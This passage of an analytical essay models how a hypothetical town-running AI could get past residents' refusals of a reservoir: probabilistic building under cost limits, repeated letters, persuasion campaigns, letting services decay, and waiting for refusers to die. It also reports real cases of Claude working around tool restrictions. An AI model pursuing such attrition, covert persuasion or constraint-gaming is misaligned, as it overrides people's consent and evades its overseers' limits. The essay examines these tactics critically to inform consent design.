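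In the town example, this prevents the AI from meeting the constraint by waiting until year 45, because building over the refusals would then count as a full cost of 1, ten times the limit. The AI could still use the lottery, since a 10% chance of building today has an expected cost of 0.1. It could also spread the lottery over many years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, it may build with a probability of about 0.55% in each year that the refusers still object, because the expected discounted cost from any year onwards is then 0.1. After about 125 years of objections, the AI is more likely than not to have flooded the valley.

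Checking every continuation also changes how hard it is to plan. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. In ordinary CMDPs, an agent loses nothing by using one. Gan and Mandal prove that under their stricter constraint an agent can do worse with one, and that finding even an approximately best stationary policy is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The problem is NP-hard even when every run ends within four steps.

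Gan and Mandal's example of a stationary policy losing out can also be applied to consent. Two starting states lead to the same later state, where the agent can take a reward of 1 that also carries a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 at one starting state and 1 everywhere else. A stationary policy has to give up the reward every time, while a policy that remembers where it started can take it after starting in the less strict state. Suppose the strict starting state is a town with refusers, the other is a town without them, and both turn into a town where nobody refuses. If building always had a cost of 1, with or without consent, a town that began with refusers could never get its reservoir, even after they had all died or freely changed their minds. Gan and Mandal do not discuss consent, so this is a reading of their example and not their proposal. But it shows that their framework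 could make an old refusal count if a designer was willing to assign costs in this unusual way.

Policies that remember their history are easier to compute than stationary ones. For every state, Gan and Mandal's algorithm keeps the set of combinations of future reward and future cost that a permitted policy could achieve. It starts with a set that is certainly too large, then repeatedly removes combinations that no permitted next step could support, rounding to a grid so that the process ends. The agent then needs to remember only one such combination to summarize its past. The resulting policy comes within a chosen margin ε of the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen δ. For a consent constraint, a limit of zero with a δ of 0.01 therefore allows a 1% chance of building over refusals.

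The algorithm runs in polynomial time only for a fixed γ. For the same ε and δ, the number of grid points in the construction grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, which lengthens as γ approaches 1. Switching from yearly to daily steps over the same century therefore multiplies the number of points by about 18 billion. The practical version avoids checking every point, but Gan and Mandal demonstrate it on a small instance with four states and five actions. A town of 1,000 people who may each say yes or no has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, even without counting who has moved.

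The table compares the limits in the hypothetical town. The penalty applies to building while someone still refuses, and it falls by 5% a year.

| Limit | Build in year 45 while all 200 refuse | Build today with a 10% chance | Build in year 55 after the last refuser has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost from the start is at most 0.1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Expected discounted cost after every history is at most 0.1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
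| No building over a present refusal at any step | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The last column is the same in every row because these limits, like the consent gate, all depend only on the town's present state. Once the last refuser has died or left, building incurs no penalty, however often the agent checks.

### How patient today's systems are

Most current AI agents run on language models. Researchers have measured how patient these models seem by offering them a choice between money now and more money later. It is hard to say whether the answers reflect the model's preferences or its idea of sound financial advice.

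*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't show this, since a hyperbolic agent with a large discount parameter k is very impatient. The shape matters for very long waits, because a hyperbolic curve eventually lies above any exponential one.

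*EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, switching the order of the options in half the repetitions. If a model's answers are consistent enough, they imply an annual interest rate. An agent would wait out the 55 years in the town if its rate was below about 1.7%. The largest five-year offer, $250, has the same ratio to $100 as the reservoir has to the smaller project, but the wait is one eleventh as long. A model could accept that offer and still have a rate far too high to wait for the reservoir.

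*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. On a standard questionnaire, the models had a k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for humans. Even so, if k is a rate per day, the usual unit for that questionnaire, a model in this range would prefer the reservoir to the smaller project only if the wait were no longer than one to two and a half years. A reservoir 55 years away would be worth between 1 and 3 units to it. Extrapolating that far is speculative, because the questionnaire's delays run to only about six months.

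A single figure may also make an agent's patience look more stable than it is. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delay and reward as regularly as discounting requires. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, reasoning step by step made a smaller model more present-biased and a larger one more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future. So an agent's patience may depend on a sentence that its operator wrote without thinking about people who refuse.

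Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Their main test model, the small Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time in these cases, mostly because of where it appeared in the list. The best commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The stronger systems can do the basic arithmetic of a ten-year delay, but this is a small part of planning for decades, which also requires an agent to keep a goal, remember the plan and continue acting on it.

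Training gives language models little practice at this. Developers usually train agents in episodes, and the agent's reward depends only on what happens before the episode ends. If an episode consists of fixing a bug, nothing that happens 55 years later can affect the reward, whatever γ is. No developer can have rewarded a model for waiting through a real half-century, though a model may still generalise from short tasks to longer-term goals.

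An agent trained in a simulated town with yearly steps could go through 55 years in minutes and learn that refusals eventually end. *EconEvals* ran models for 100 periods as buyers, schedulers and sellers in a simulated economy, where they could leave notes for themselves from one period to the next. In the simplest pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated how the market would drift in 10 of 12 runs. These were tests rather than training, and nobody in them refused anything, but a waiting agent needs the same skill of forecasting a slow, predictable change and timing its actions to it.

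The most relevant real cases involve agents that did not wait. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company classes most of these behaviours as "persistence", where Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said it was changing its training.

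These incidents show that a current model sometimes treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task when it should have treated it as a reason to stop. They are very different from a plan to outlast anybody, because they happened during particular tasks and the restrictions were technical barriers rather than people's refusals. Claude also bypassed the restrictions at once, whereas an agent that waits obeys a restriction until it lapses. If an agent that treated restrictions as obstacles met a refusal it could not bypass, and its horizon was far too short for a 55-year wait, it would have more to gain from asking the refusers again than from outliving them.

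## Wearing down people who are still refusing

The AI can keep asking and needs each person to agree only once, so even a small chance of agreement adds up. Suppose the AI writes to each of the 200 refusers every month, and each letter has a 1% chance of producing a signature, however many letters came before it. The chance that a resident is still refusing after n letters is 0.99ⁿ. After 69 letters, just under half of the refusers are still refusing, so the AI has the 100 signatures it needs under Rule B in less than six years. After 100 letters, 37% are still refusing.

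Even a fairly impatient agent can find a six-year wait worthwhile. With a yearly γ of 0.9, a reservoir 69 months away is worth about 55 units, more than the smaller project's 40. An agent that writes weekly waits 16 months instead.

The 1% doesn't have to come from people changing their minds. Some residents will sign because they are tired, or because they think the form is about parking, and somebody will press the wrong button. If the AI treats every signature as final, an error rate of 1% a month is all it needs. (Such a yes may well fail the voluntariness condition.)

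Rule A is much harder to satisfy this way because the AI needs all 200 signatures. On the same assumptions, it would have to send monthly letters for 47 years (564 letters) to have an even chance of getting them.

### If the answers are not independent

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each answer is independent of the person's earlier answers. The table shows roughly how long the AI would have to ask, once a month, for a 50% chance of satisfying each rule. The percentages are invented, and the original 800 are assumed to keep agreeing.

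| How the 200 refusers respond | Rule B | Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance of agreeing to each request | 6 years | 47 years |
| Half have a 2% chance, and half will never agree | 21 years | Never |
| They decide as a bloc, with a 1% chance each month | 6 years | 6 years |
| The chance starts at 1%, and each request reduces it by a fiftieth | Never | Never |
| Each has a 1% chance, but 3% of those who have agreed withdraw each month | Practically never | Practically never |

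The second row is probably closer to real life than the first, since people vary in how easy they are to persuade. The people who are easier to persuade sign early, so the AI's success rate falls over time, and an agent that extrapolated from its first year would be far too optimistic. If 101 of the refusers could never be persuaded, instead of 100, Rule B would hold for as long as they lived there.

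Refusing as a bloc protects the residents if it makes them less likely to agree. But if the bloc is as likely to give in as a single resident would be, the AI no longer has to win over 200 residents separately. It only needs the residents' association to give in during one bad month, so Rule A becomes no safer than Rule B.

In the fourth row, people become slightly more annoyed each time they are asked. Only about 39% ever sign, however long the AI keeps writing, because the later letters persuade almost no one. An agent that understood this would ask less often and choose more carefully when to ask.

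Being able to withdraw consent protects people only if they do it fast enough. If 1% of those who have agreed change their minds each month, the same rate at which refusers give in, about half of the 200 will agree at any time. At least 100 will agree in slightly more than half of all months, and the AI can build in any of those months. If 3% withdraw each month, about 50 of the 200 will agree at any time, and the number is so unlikely to reach 100 by chance that the AI could wait for millennia without seeing it happen.

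### What delay costs the refusers

The people in the valley face other pressures besides the letters. A farmer whose roof leaks has to decide whether to pay for a new one that would last thirty years when the house may be under a lake in ten. She may also want a lawyer to read each new version of the plans. Meanwhile, the AI has a road budget and little reason to spend it resurfacing a road it expects to flood. It can reach that decision through ordinary planning, without intending to drive anyone out, but the unrepaired road still makes the farmer's life harder.

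The AI also loses something by waiting, since it has to do without the smaller project. Game theorists have studied contests like this for decades, and in their models the outcome depends largely on which side loses more from delay.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) introduced the standard model of bargaining, in which two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. This continues until somebody accepts. Suppose the farmer would sell her land for as little as 300,000 euros and it is worth 400,000 to the AI, so the pie is the 100,000 difference. They make one offer a year. The AI's discount factor (δ) is 0.99, and the farmer's is 0.90.

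The AI should offer her just enough that she doesn't gain by refusing. Call the AI's share a when it proposes, and the farmer's share h when she does. If she refuses, she can get h next year, which is worth δ_h × h to her now, so 1 − a = δ_h × h. The same reasoning applied to her offers gives 1 − h = δ_a × a. Solving the two equations gives

a = (1 − δ_h) / (1 − δ_a δ_h) = 0.10 / 0.109 ≈ 92%.

The AI therefore offers about 308,000 euros and the farmer accepts immediately. If she had been as patient as the AI, she would have got almost 350,000. Letting her make the first offer would only raise her share of the pie from 8% to about 9%.

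In this model, the patient AI gets its 92% without anyone waiting, because both sides can foresee what would happen if they did. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of discounting. If the player who proposes first loses less per round, that player gets everything being divided, however small the difference.

But the model assumes that the farmer would sell at some price, and some of the refusers wouldn't. If her parents are buried in the valley and no sum would make her agree, a sale creates no gain for the two sides to split, and she wants there to be no deal. Impatience doesn't weaken her position, because she isn't waiting for anything. This changes if delay becomes unpleasant enough, for example because the AI lets the road decay. She may still not want to sell, but she now wants the dispute to end, and because the AI can offer her that, she may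 start to bargain.

### Who gives up first

A war of attrition is a better model for such a dispute. Both sides lose more the longer it continues, and it ends when one of them gives up. Biologists devised the first such models to study conflict between animals.

Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) begin with two players who each know what the prize is worth to both of them. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), one player gives up immediately because the other never will. In another, both fight on and quit at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between fighting and quitting. Oddly, in this second equilibrium, if fighting costs each side 1 per unit of time and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other, the player who values it less wins two times out of three.

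Levin gets more sensible results by adding a small chance that each player is a type who never quits. A refuser who enjoys the valley every day and loses nothing by staying fits that description well. Levin also allows for players who gain from every day the contest continues, and the other side can't tell by looking whether it faces one.

To apply this to the town, suppose the farmer's legal bills come to 3,000 euros a year and permanent safety from the reservoir is worth 30,000 to her. She should then keep fighting only if the AI has at least a 10% chance of giving up each year. Suppose the AI's waiting costs it 1% of its prize each year, so it needs only a 1% chance that she gives up. Write k for the ratio of these two figures, here 0.1, p for the chance that the AI never quits, and q for the chance that she never does. When q is less than pᵏ, Levin's solution implies that she gives in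 at the very start with probability

1 − q / pᵏ.

If p and q are both 5%, this comes to 93%. A person facing a far more patient opponent usually doesn't fight at all. If the AI lost nothing by waiting, k would be 0, and every refuser who would ever give in would do so on the first day.

Her best protection is a reputation for stubbornness. If there is a 50% chance that she will never give in, the probability that she yields at the start drops to 33%. Once the chance that she will never give in passes 74%, the AI becomes the side that may give up immediately, even though delay hurts it proportionately a tenth as much. Doubling the legal bills in the 50% case raises the probability that she yields at the start from 33% to 42%.

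Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show that bargaining becomes a war of attrition if each side may be a type that never moves from its demand and both can make offers frequently. A player is stronger if it is more likely to be such a type, if its opponent is less patient, or if it demands less. As the chance that either player is such a type approaches zero, patience again determines the split, provided there are many possible demands to imitate. The players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates, which gives the AI and the farmer a split of about 91 to 9, close to Rubinstein's.

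Stubbornness is much more powerful when only one side has it. In work on *reputational bargaining*, the economist Roger Myerson showed that if one player has even a small chance of being committed to a fixed demand, and both are patient, that player gets close to the demand regardless of whom delay hurts more. Residents with a long record of never selling might therefore hold off a much more patient AI. But an AI's designers can publish its code, and if the code shows that the AI never drops a project, its stubbornness is about as credible as any opponent's could be. If residents know instead that it gives up after the third refusal, anyone who can refuse three times will outlast it.

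People who care a lot may still give in. Myatt (2005) found that in a slightly modified war of attrition, the player whom others expect to be weaker almost always quits at once, even if that player values the prize more. So a resident who loves the valley might give up because everyone, including her, assumes that people like her lose to the town's AI.

These results assume players who calculate perfectly, and few residents would work out pᵏ before answering a letter. But there is some evidence that people follow the broad logic. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory and included some obstinate players. The human subjects imitated these players, as the theory predicts.

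Landlords and protected tenants are perhaps the most familiar example outside the laboratory. A tenant protected from eviction might pay 1,000 a month for a flat that would rent for 3,000 if she left. Until 2019, many New York landlords had a similar reason to want a tenant gone, because a vacant apartment could leave rent regulation if its legal rent was high enough. The landlord gains 2,000 a month if the tenant leaves, and she would lose about as much by moving to a similar flat at the market rent. Since they have nearly the same amount at stake, the outcome probably depends on how hard waiting is for each of them, and the landlord can make it harder for her. If he takes six weeks to repair her boiler, he makes staying more difficult for her and saves himself money. The town's AI would have the same kind of power over people who refuse, through every road, drain and bus route in the valley.

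### Cookie banners and second referendums

Websites in Europe have been asking people for years whether they accept cookies, the small files that let companies track them. Across more than four million recorded visits, only 1–4% of visitors refused when refusing took more than one click. When the banner had a one-click button to reject everything, about 21% refused. Most people who would refuse if it were as easy as accepting seem not to when it takes more clicks.

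*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes two online experiments, the first with designs that nudge people towards accepting and the second with designs that nudge them towards privacy. It raises the concern that an overwhelming number of requests may make people indifferent to them over time, which would be the purest form of attrition. But the click figures only show that people refuse less often on a single occasion when refusing takes a little extra effort. They don't show whether a person's fiftieth banner wears her down more than her first. The stakes are also tiny, so the results may not apply to more serious decisions. Someone who accepts cookies to read a recipe may still carefully read a letter about her farm.

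European governments have repeated several referendums after losing them. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 50.7% to 49.3% in June 1992. Eleven months later, 56.7% voted for it. In Ireland, 53.9% voted against the Nice Treaty in 2001, and 62.9% voted for it in 2002. Irish voters also rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, by 53.4%, before 67.1% voted for it in 2009.

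Voters getting tired of saying no doesn't explain all three results. About 529,000 people voted against the Nice treaty the first time and about 535,000 the second, while the yes vote doubled from 453,000 to 906,000 as turnout rose from 35% to 49%. The opponents hadn't weakened as a group, but they were outvoted by people who had stayed at home before, much as newcomers who agree can satisfy Rule B while all 200 refusers still refuse. Lisbon looks more like a real loss of refusals, since the no vote fell from about 862,000 to 595,000. But a severe financial crisis had struck Ireland between the votes, and many people thought it made membership of the Union more valuable.

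Defenders of the second votes argue that voters faced a different question the second time. This is a good argument for Denmark. After the first vote, the other member states agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, Union citizenship and parts of the cooperation on justice. The refusal won lasting exemptions, and Danes kept the one on defence until they voted to give it up in 2022. Ireland got less. Before the second Lisbon vote, it received guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and a promise that every country would keep its own member of the European Commission, but the treaty's text stayed the same.

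Critics reply that neither government held another vote on the same treaty after the yes. The valley case has the same asymmetry, and changing the terms doesn't remove it, but it does change what the second request means. An AI that sends the same letter for the sixty-ninth time has treated the refusal as a failed attempt, whereas if it proposes a smaller dam in a place that spares the graves, it has treated the refusal as information about what people want.

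### How far an AI can talk people round

So far the AI has only asked, but it could also argue, and recent experiments suggest that it would argue better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did.

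The figures for opponents are the most relevant to a consent rule. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. If the 200 refusers were as easy to persuade, one conversation each with the AI would persuade 96 of them, four short of what Rule B requires. They would surely be harder to persuade, because their farms are at stake, while the participants were giving opinions about national policy in a paid survey and lost nothing by changing them.

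The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words a message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims. This complicates a consent rule that relies on disclosure, since a flood of information may be more likely to get people to sign than to help them understand.

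Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised much more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

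Fading consent matters to a waiting agent only if the consent has to last. If signatures only have to be valid on the day building starts, the AI could talk to every refuser in the same week and start building at the end of it. If residents had ten months to withdraw, many of the signatures might be gone by then.

An AI might instead try to influence people slowly, without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot,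 and some of these finished with one conversation in which the AI openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

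Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But lack of opportunity isn't the full explanation, because the third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third and were no more persuaded.

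The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the two months, so they don't support extrapolating from it. If the 1 point did accumulate every eight weeks, it would reach 50 points in under eight years. People given the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. That gives a company a commercial reason to hold back, but residents of a town run by a single AI couldn't go elsewhere so easily.

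A long campaign might still weaken refusals without reversing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had no visible effect. A resident who is less sure of her refusal may be more willing to sign when the next letter arrives. If she signs, she may also be less sure of that decision, which would make withdrawal more common.

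Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the impressive results from studies have not turned into persuasion in everyday life. The two experiments suggest that this is because an AI persuades people best when they sit down and discuss the subject with it, which they rarely do outside studies. A consent rule removes that obstacle, because it gives the AI a legitimate reason to start the conversation with everyone who refuses, and to start it again after each refusal. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. For a waiting agent, the answer matters more than the size of any single effect. Eight weeks of hints seem to do little and the effect of one frank talk mostly wears off, but neither experiment tested a frank talk every month for six years.

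## Replacing refusers through death and departure

An AI that never changes anybody's mind can still satisfy Rule B, because residents die or move away and others take their places. How long it has to wait depends on how quickly the population turns over and how many newcomers refuse.

### How fast the share of refusers falls

Suppose a fraction h of the town's residents die or leave each year, and the same number of people move in or grow up. Let r be the share of residents who refuse. If refusers leave at the same rate as everyone else, departures reduce r by h × r a year. If a share q of the newcomers refuse, arrivals add h × q. So

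dr/dt = h(q − r).

The gap between r and q therefore shrinks by the same percentage every year. If the share of refusers starts at r₀, then after t years it is

r(t) = q + (r₀ − q)e^(−ht).

In the town of 1,000, r₀ is 20%, and Rule B lets the AI build once r has fallen to 10%. If q is 5% and h is 2%, both invented values, the gap between r and q has to shrink from 15 percentage points to 5, which takes ln 3 / 0.02, or about 55 years. The wait is worthwhile if the yearly γ is 0.99 but not if it is 0.98.

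| Yearly turnover (h) | Newcomers who refuse (q) | Years until Rule B allows the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 55 |
| 4% | 5% | 27 |
| 2% | 0% | 35 |
| 2% | 8% | 90 |
| 2% | 9% | 120 |
| 2% | 10% or more | Never |

Doubling the turnover halves the wait. The newcomers' views matter even more when their refusal rate is near the threshold, since the wait more than doubles if 9% of them refuse instead of 5%. If 10% refuse, the overall share of refusers approaches the threshold but never reaches it.

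That "never" is true of the average, but the number of refusers in a real town would vary by chance. If each newcomer independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the number would by chance fall low enough for the AI to build after roughly 150 years. At 12%, the town would meet the threshold in about 3% of years in the long run, though the AI might wait centuries for the first of them. At 15%, the AI could wait practically forever.

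Passive waiting fails under Rule A if newcomers refuse with any regularity. If q is 5%, the town always has about 50 refusers. Even if q is 1%, it has about ten, and the chance of finding none on a given day is about 1 in 23,000. Chance helps only when refusal is extremely rare. If one newcomer in a thousand refuses, the town has no refusers about 37% of the time.

### Why real deaths end the wait sooner

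If no newcomer ever refuses, Rule A only requires the original 200 refusers to go. With constant turnover, this takes about 294 years on average. While k refusers remain, the average wait for the next departure is 1/(0.02k) years, so the total is

50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 294.

The last refuser alone accounts for 50 of those years.

No human population has the same turnover rate at every age. Constant turnover would give a resident aged 120 the same 2% yearly chance of dying or moving away as a resident aged 20, so 27 of the 200 would still be in the valley after a century. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If the youngest refusers are 18 and the longest-lived reaches about 100, the last refuser will die after about 80 years, even if nobody moves away.

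Ageing can shorten the wait under Rule B too. Suppose every adult stays in the town for exactly 50 years, which also gives a turnover of 2%, and refusal is equally common at every age. With q at 5%, the AI has to wait until only a third of the original residents are left, which takes 33 years instead of 55. The wait is shorter still if the refusers are mostly old. If most of them are in their twenties, the number of refusers may barely fall for decades and then drop to almost none within a few years.

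Longer human lives would lengthen the wait. The wait is proportional to how long people stay, so doubling the average stay from 50 years to 100 would double the wait from 55 years to 110, which is more than the 91 years an agent with a γ of 0.99 is willing to wait. People who lived much longer would also have more time to change their minds, but the AI could no longer count on their deaths.

### How much public opinion changes by replacement

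The formula assumes that nobody who stays changes their mind. Sociologists can test this with surveys that repeat the same question over many years. The 1973 and 2018 surveys had different respondents, but both include each respondent's date of birth, so researchers can compare the answers of the same birth cohort (everyone born in a given period) at the two dates.

*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) examines answers to a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share of people who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

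To divide up the rise, they fitted a straight-line model that predicts a person's answer from the survey year and the person's birth year. The slope for survey year, multiplied by the length of the period, estimates how much opinion changed within cohorts. The slope for birth year, multiplied by the rise in average birth year, estimates the effect of replacement. Within-cohort change came to 27.2 percentage points and replacement to 17.4.

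Replacement alone therefore added about 0.4 points a year, on an issue where the generations differed greatly. In the town, the share of refusers falls by an average of 0.18 points a year over the 55 years. That rate is well within what real populations have shown, if newcomers differ that much from the people they replace.

The two effects don't always work in the same direction. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement added 4.8 points of acceptance, but people within each cohort became less accepting, which subtracted 4.6. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, recalls James A. Davis's description of American opinion in the Reagan years as "conservative weather" in a liberalising climate. An AI that had relied on replacement in 1973 would have waited 18 years for a net gain of about 0.2 points. Between 2002 and 2018, by contrast, within-cohort change added 21 points and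 replacement added 8.2.

Support for same-sex marriage rose just as fast, from 11.6% of Americans in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, according to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* cites Pew polls in which support rose from 34% in 2003 to 49% in 2013, and argues that this was too fast for replacement to explain. The formula supports this, since a turnover of 2% a year would have raised support by only about 12 points in those ten years even if every newcomer had been in favour.

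Other opinions have changed almost entirely because older people died and younger people replaced them. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that in 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of those born before 1928 and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, only a quarter of all Americans wanted the ban, although views within both cohorts had hardly changed.

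This case also shows how assuming constant turnover can give the wrong result. If support for a ban starts at 42%, 25% of newcomers favour it, and turnover is 2% a year, the formula predicts 32% support after 47 years. Actual support was lower, probably because in 1972 it was strongest among the oldest people. By 2019, anyone born before 1928 was over 90.

Replacement would do little for either side on abortion. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds minimal differences between American generations and larger ones between survey years. Opinion turned conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and conservative again in the early 2000s, and has since drifted toward the liberal side. If the reservoir were an issue like this, newcomers would refuse about as often as the people they replaced, and the AI would have to wait for opinion to swing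 instead.

It may be possible to guess which refusers will never change their minds. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* compares two models of international survey data, one that keeps each cohort's average opinion fixed and one that lets it drift. Where the second model explains little more than the first, most of the change comes from replacement. This is more common for topics that people find hard to discuss. Neighbours who avoid talking about the reservoir might therefore keep their views for life, which would make it easier to predict when the last refusal will end.

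### How often individuals change their minds for good

A cohort's average can stay the same while its members change their minds in opposite directions. To see whether individuals change, researchers need a panel survey, in which the same people are questioned repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people were asked three times between 2006 and 2014.

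The method relies on the third answer. If people who change their answer between the first and second interviews have really changed their minds, most should repeat the new answer at the third. If they were only wavering, or ticked the wrong box, they should be about as likely to go back to the old answer as to repeat the new one.

For example, 2,259 people were asked in three interviews whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second. If none of those changes had been lasting, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. But 147 did, and the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

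About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. On most of the rest, lasting change affected less than 1% of people, and it affected no more than 5% on any question. On some subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change disappeared among people over 30. But all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, which fits the pattern within cohorts.

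A figure below 1% can still matter because replacement is slow too. In the town, deaths and departures reduce the share of refusers by about 0.6 percentage points in the first two years. If 1% of residents changed their minds for good in that time, all from no to yes, this would help the AI more than replacement did. Normally some people would change from yes to no and cancel part of the effect. A waiting AI would benefit most from a shift that moves everyone's answers the same way, but Kiley and Vaisey warn that their model can't detect such a shift because its constant term absorbs it.

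Later work has mostly refined this picture. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and found that individual change was common but generally small, and less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while longer ones have found changes after major life events. Fifty-five years is long enough for a refuser to marry, have children, lose a parent and retire, so short panels probably understate how many of the 200 would change their minds.

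### Planck's principle and the deaths of eminent scientists

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that knows it. If he was right, it is easier to outlive opponents than to persuade them, even when they are scientists, whose job is to follow the evidence.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. Older geologists, for example, accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. But scientific revolutions are rare and hard to resist once the evidence is available, so the economists studied ordinary research in the life sciences.

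One study identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. It compared their small fields with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. Relative to the comparison fields, papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7% after a death, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline.

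The additional papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%. The additional papers tended to cite recent work from outside the field, and the growth came mostly from papers that didn't cite the dead scientist. Outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field before wrote most of them, though many were experienced researchers rather than the new generation Planck had in mind.

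This supports only part of Planck's principle. Azoulay and colleagues found that one person's death can change what many other people do. But they counted papers and grants, so they can't tell whether anyone's beliefs changed, and the new work rarely overturned what the field already accepted. Few of the scientists who died had held formal power over their fields. Only three had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three had edited journals. The study suggests that outsiders had simply been reluctant to challenge them.

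The same could happen in the town. The replacement formula counts every refuser as one person in a thousand, but some refusers have more influence than others. If a respected farmer leads the opposition, people who like the reservoir may keep quiet or buy houses elsewhere while she is alive. Her death would then remove more than one refusal. But the scientists' fields also grew less when their collaborators held influential positions, although the differences were often inconclusive. If the farmer left behind a well-run residents' association, it might slow the AI down long after her death.

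### Learning systems that change their own users

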